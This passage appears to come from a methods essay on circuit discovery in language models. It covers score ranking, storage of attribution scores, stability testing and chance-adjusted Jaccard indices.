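*Induction Meets Biology* shows why it matters whether a study ranks neurons by signed score or by magnitude. The paper ranked the neurons of two protein models by magnitude and found that some neurons active in repeated sequences have an inhibitory role. A ranking by signed score would probably have left out neurons that work against the right answer.

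The ranking also limits what researchers can conclude when a circuit leaves out an edge. They can't conclude from a signed ranking that a model has no harmful edges, or from a low average of signed scores that an edge is unimportant on every prompt.

Claims about stability need the same care. The detailed analysis in the protein study covered only the attention heads that its searches found consistently, which left 149 of the 1,152 heads in one model. This filter is a sensible way to find heads that matter reliably, but if two heads can replace each other and each search finds only one of them, it may discard both.

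### Is it too much to ask?

One objection is that the field is too young for standards and that they could discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that passing a checklist should never count as proof of quality. The list above fits this approach because researchers can make their own choices as long as they describe them.

Storage is usually a small concern. At four bytes per score, the scores for all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts take up 130 megabytes. Scores for the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B take up about 1.5 gigabytes. Scores for single neurons and attention channels in the same model would take up 4.7 gigabytes, and keeping token positions separate would take more.

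If this is too much, researchers can publish three totals for each edge: the sum of its signed scores, the sum of their absolute values and the sum of their squares. With these totals and the number of prompts, others can calculate the signed mean, its magnitude, the mean absolute value and the root mean square. For Llama-3.2-1B, the file would be smaller than 5 megabytes. Other researchers could not calculate medians or draw bootstrap samples from it, but they could compare templates if it included separate totals for each.

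Saved scores also let researchers test stability with much less compute. Méloux and colleagues reran the whole search for each of their 100 samples. With EAP-IG and matched corrupted prompts, an edge's score on one prompt doesn't depend on the other prompts in the sample, so researchers can score each prompt once, then average different samples of the saved scores and apply the selection rule to each. This shortcut is not exact if the baseline is a mean over the dataset, because the mean changes with the sample. Testing the faithfulness of 100 circuits on 1,000 prompts would still take 100,000 runs, but exact patching of every edge would take far more.

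A more serious objection is that fixed defaults can hide results. If every study averaged scores first and then ranked edges by magnitude, circuits would be easier to compare, but they would all omit edges whose effects cancel across prompts. Agreement between studies could then make these edges look irrelevant. Defaults in the test can also hide results, as when a tool limits faithfulness to between 0 and 1. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by publishing the default circuit for comparison, a second circuit that fits their claim if the default doesn't, and the scores behind both.

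### The same Jaccard index at different sizes

The proposed threshold of 0.8 is much harder to pass for some circuits than for others. If two circuits have *n* edges each, and each has *k* edges that the other lacks, their Jaccard index is (*n* − *k*)/(*n* + *k*). The table shows how many edges can differ before the index drops to 0.8 or below.

| Edges in each circuit | Index if one edge differs | Edges that can differ |
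|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 111 |

Two five-edge circuits pass only if they are identical, while two 1,000-edge circuits can differ in 11 percent of their edges and still pass.

Circuits that contain most of the model overlap heavily by chance. If two circuits each contain a randomly chosen proportion *p* of a large number of components, their expected Jaccard index is about *p*/(2 − *p*). This is 0.54 when *p* is 70 percent and 0.8 when *p* is 89 percent.

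This affects the stability results for CircuitKIT. Over three samples of prompts, Seth and colleagues found average indices of 0.80 to 0.92 for six models on two tasks, but their circuits kept about 70 percent of the components. For IOI in GPT-2 small, their index was 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the circuits of Méloux and colleagues. One way to adjust for chance is to subtract the expected index *c* from the observed index *J* and divide by the largest possible improvement:

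$$J_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{J-c}{1-c}.$$

The adjusted index is 0.57 for Seth and colleagues' circuits and still 0.67 for the much smaller ones, so the order reverses. The comparison is rough, because one study selected heads and MLPs while the other selected edges, and the studies used different numbers of samples. A study that reports a Jaccard index should therefore also give the size of its circuits, the number of components or edges it chose from, and the index expected by chance.
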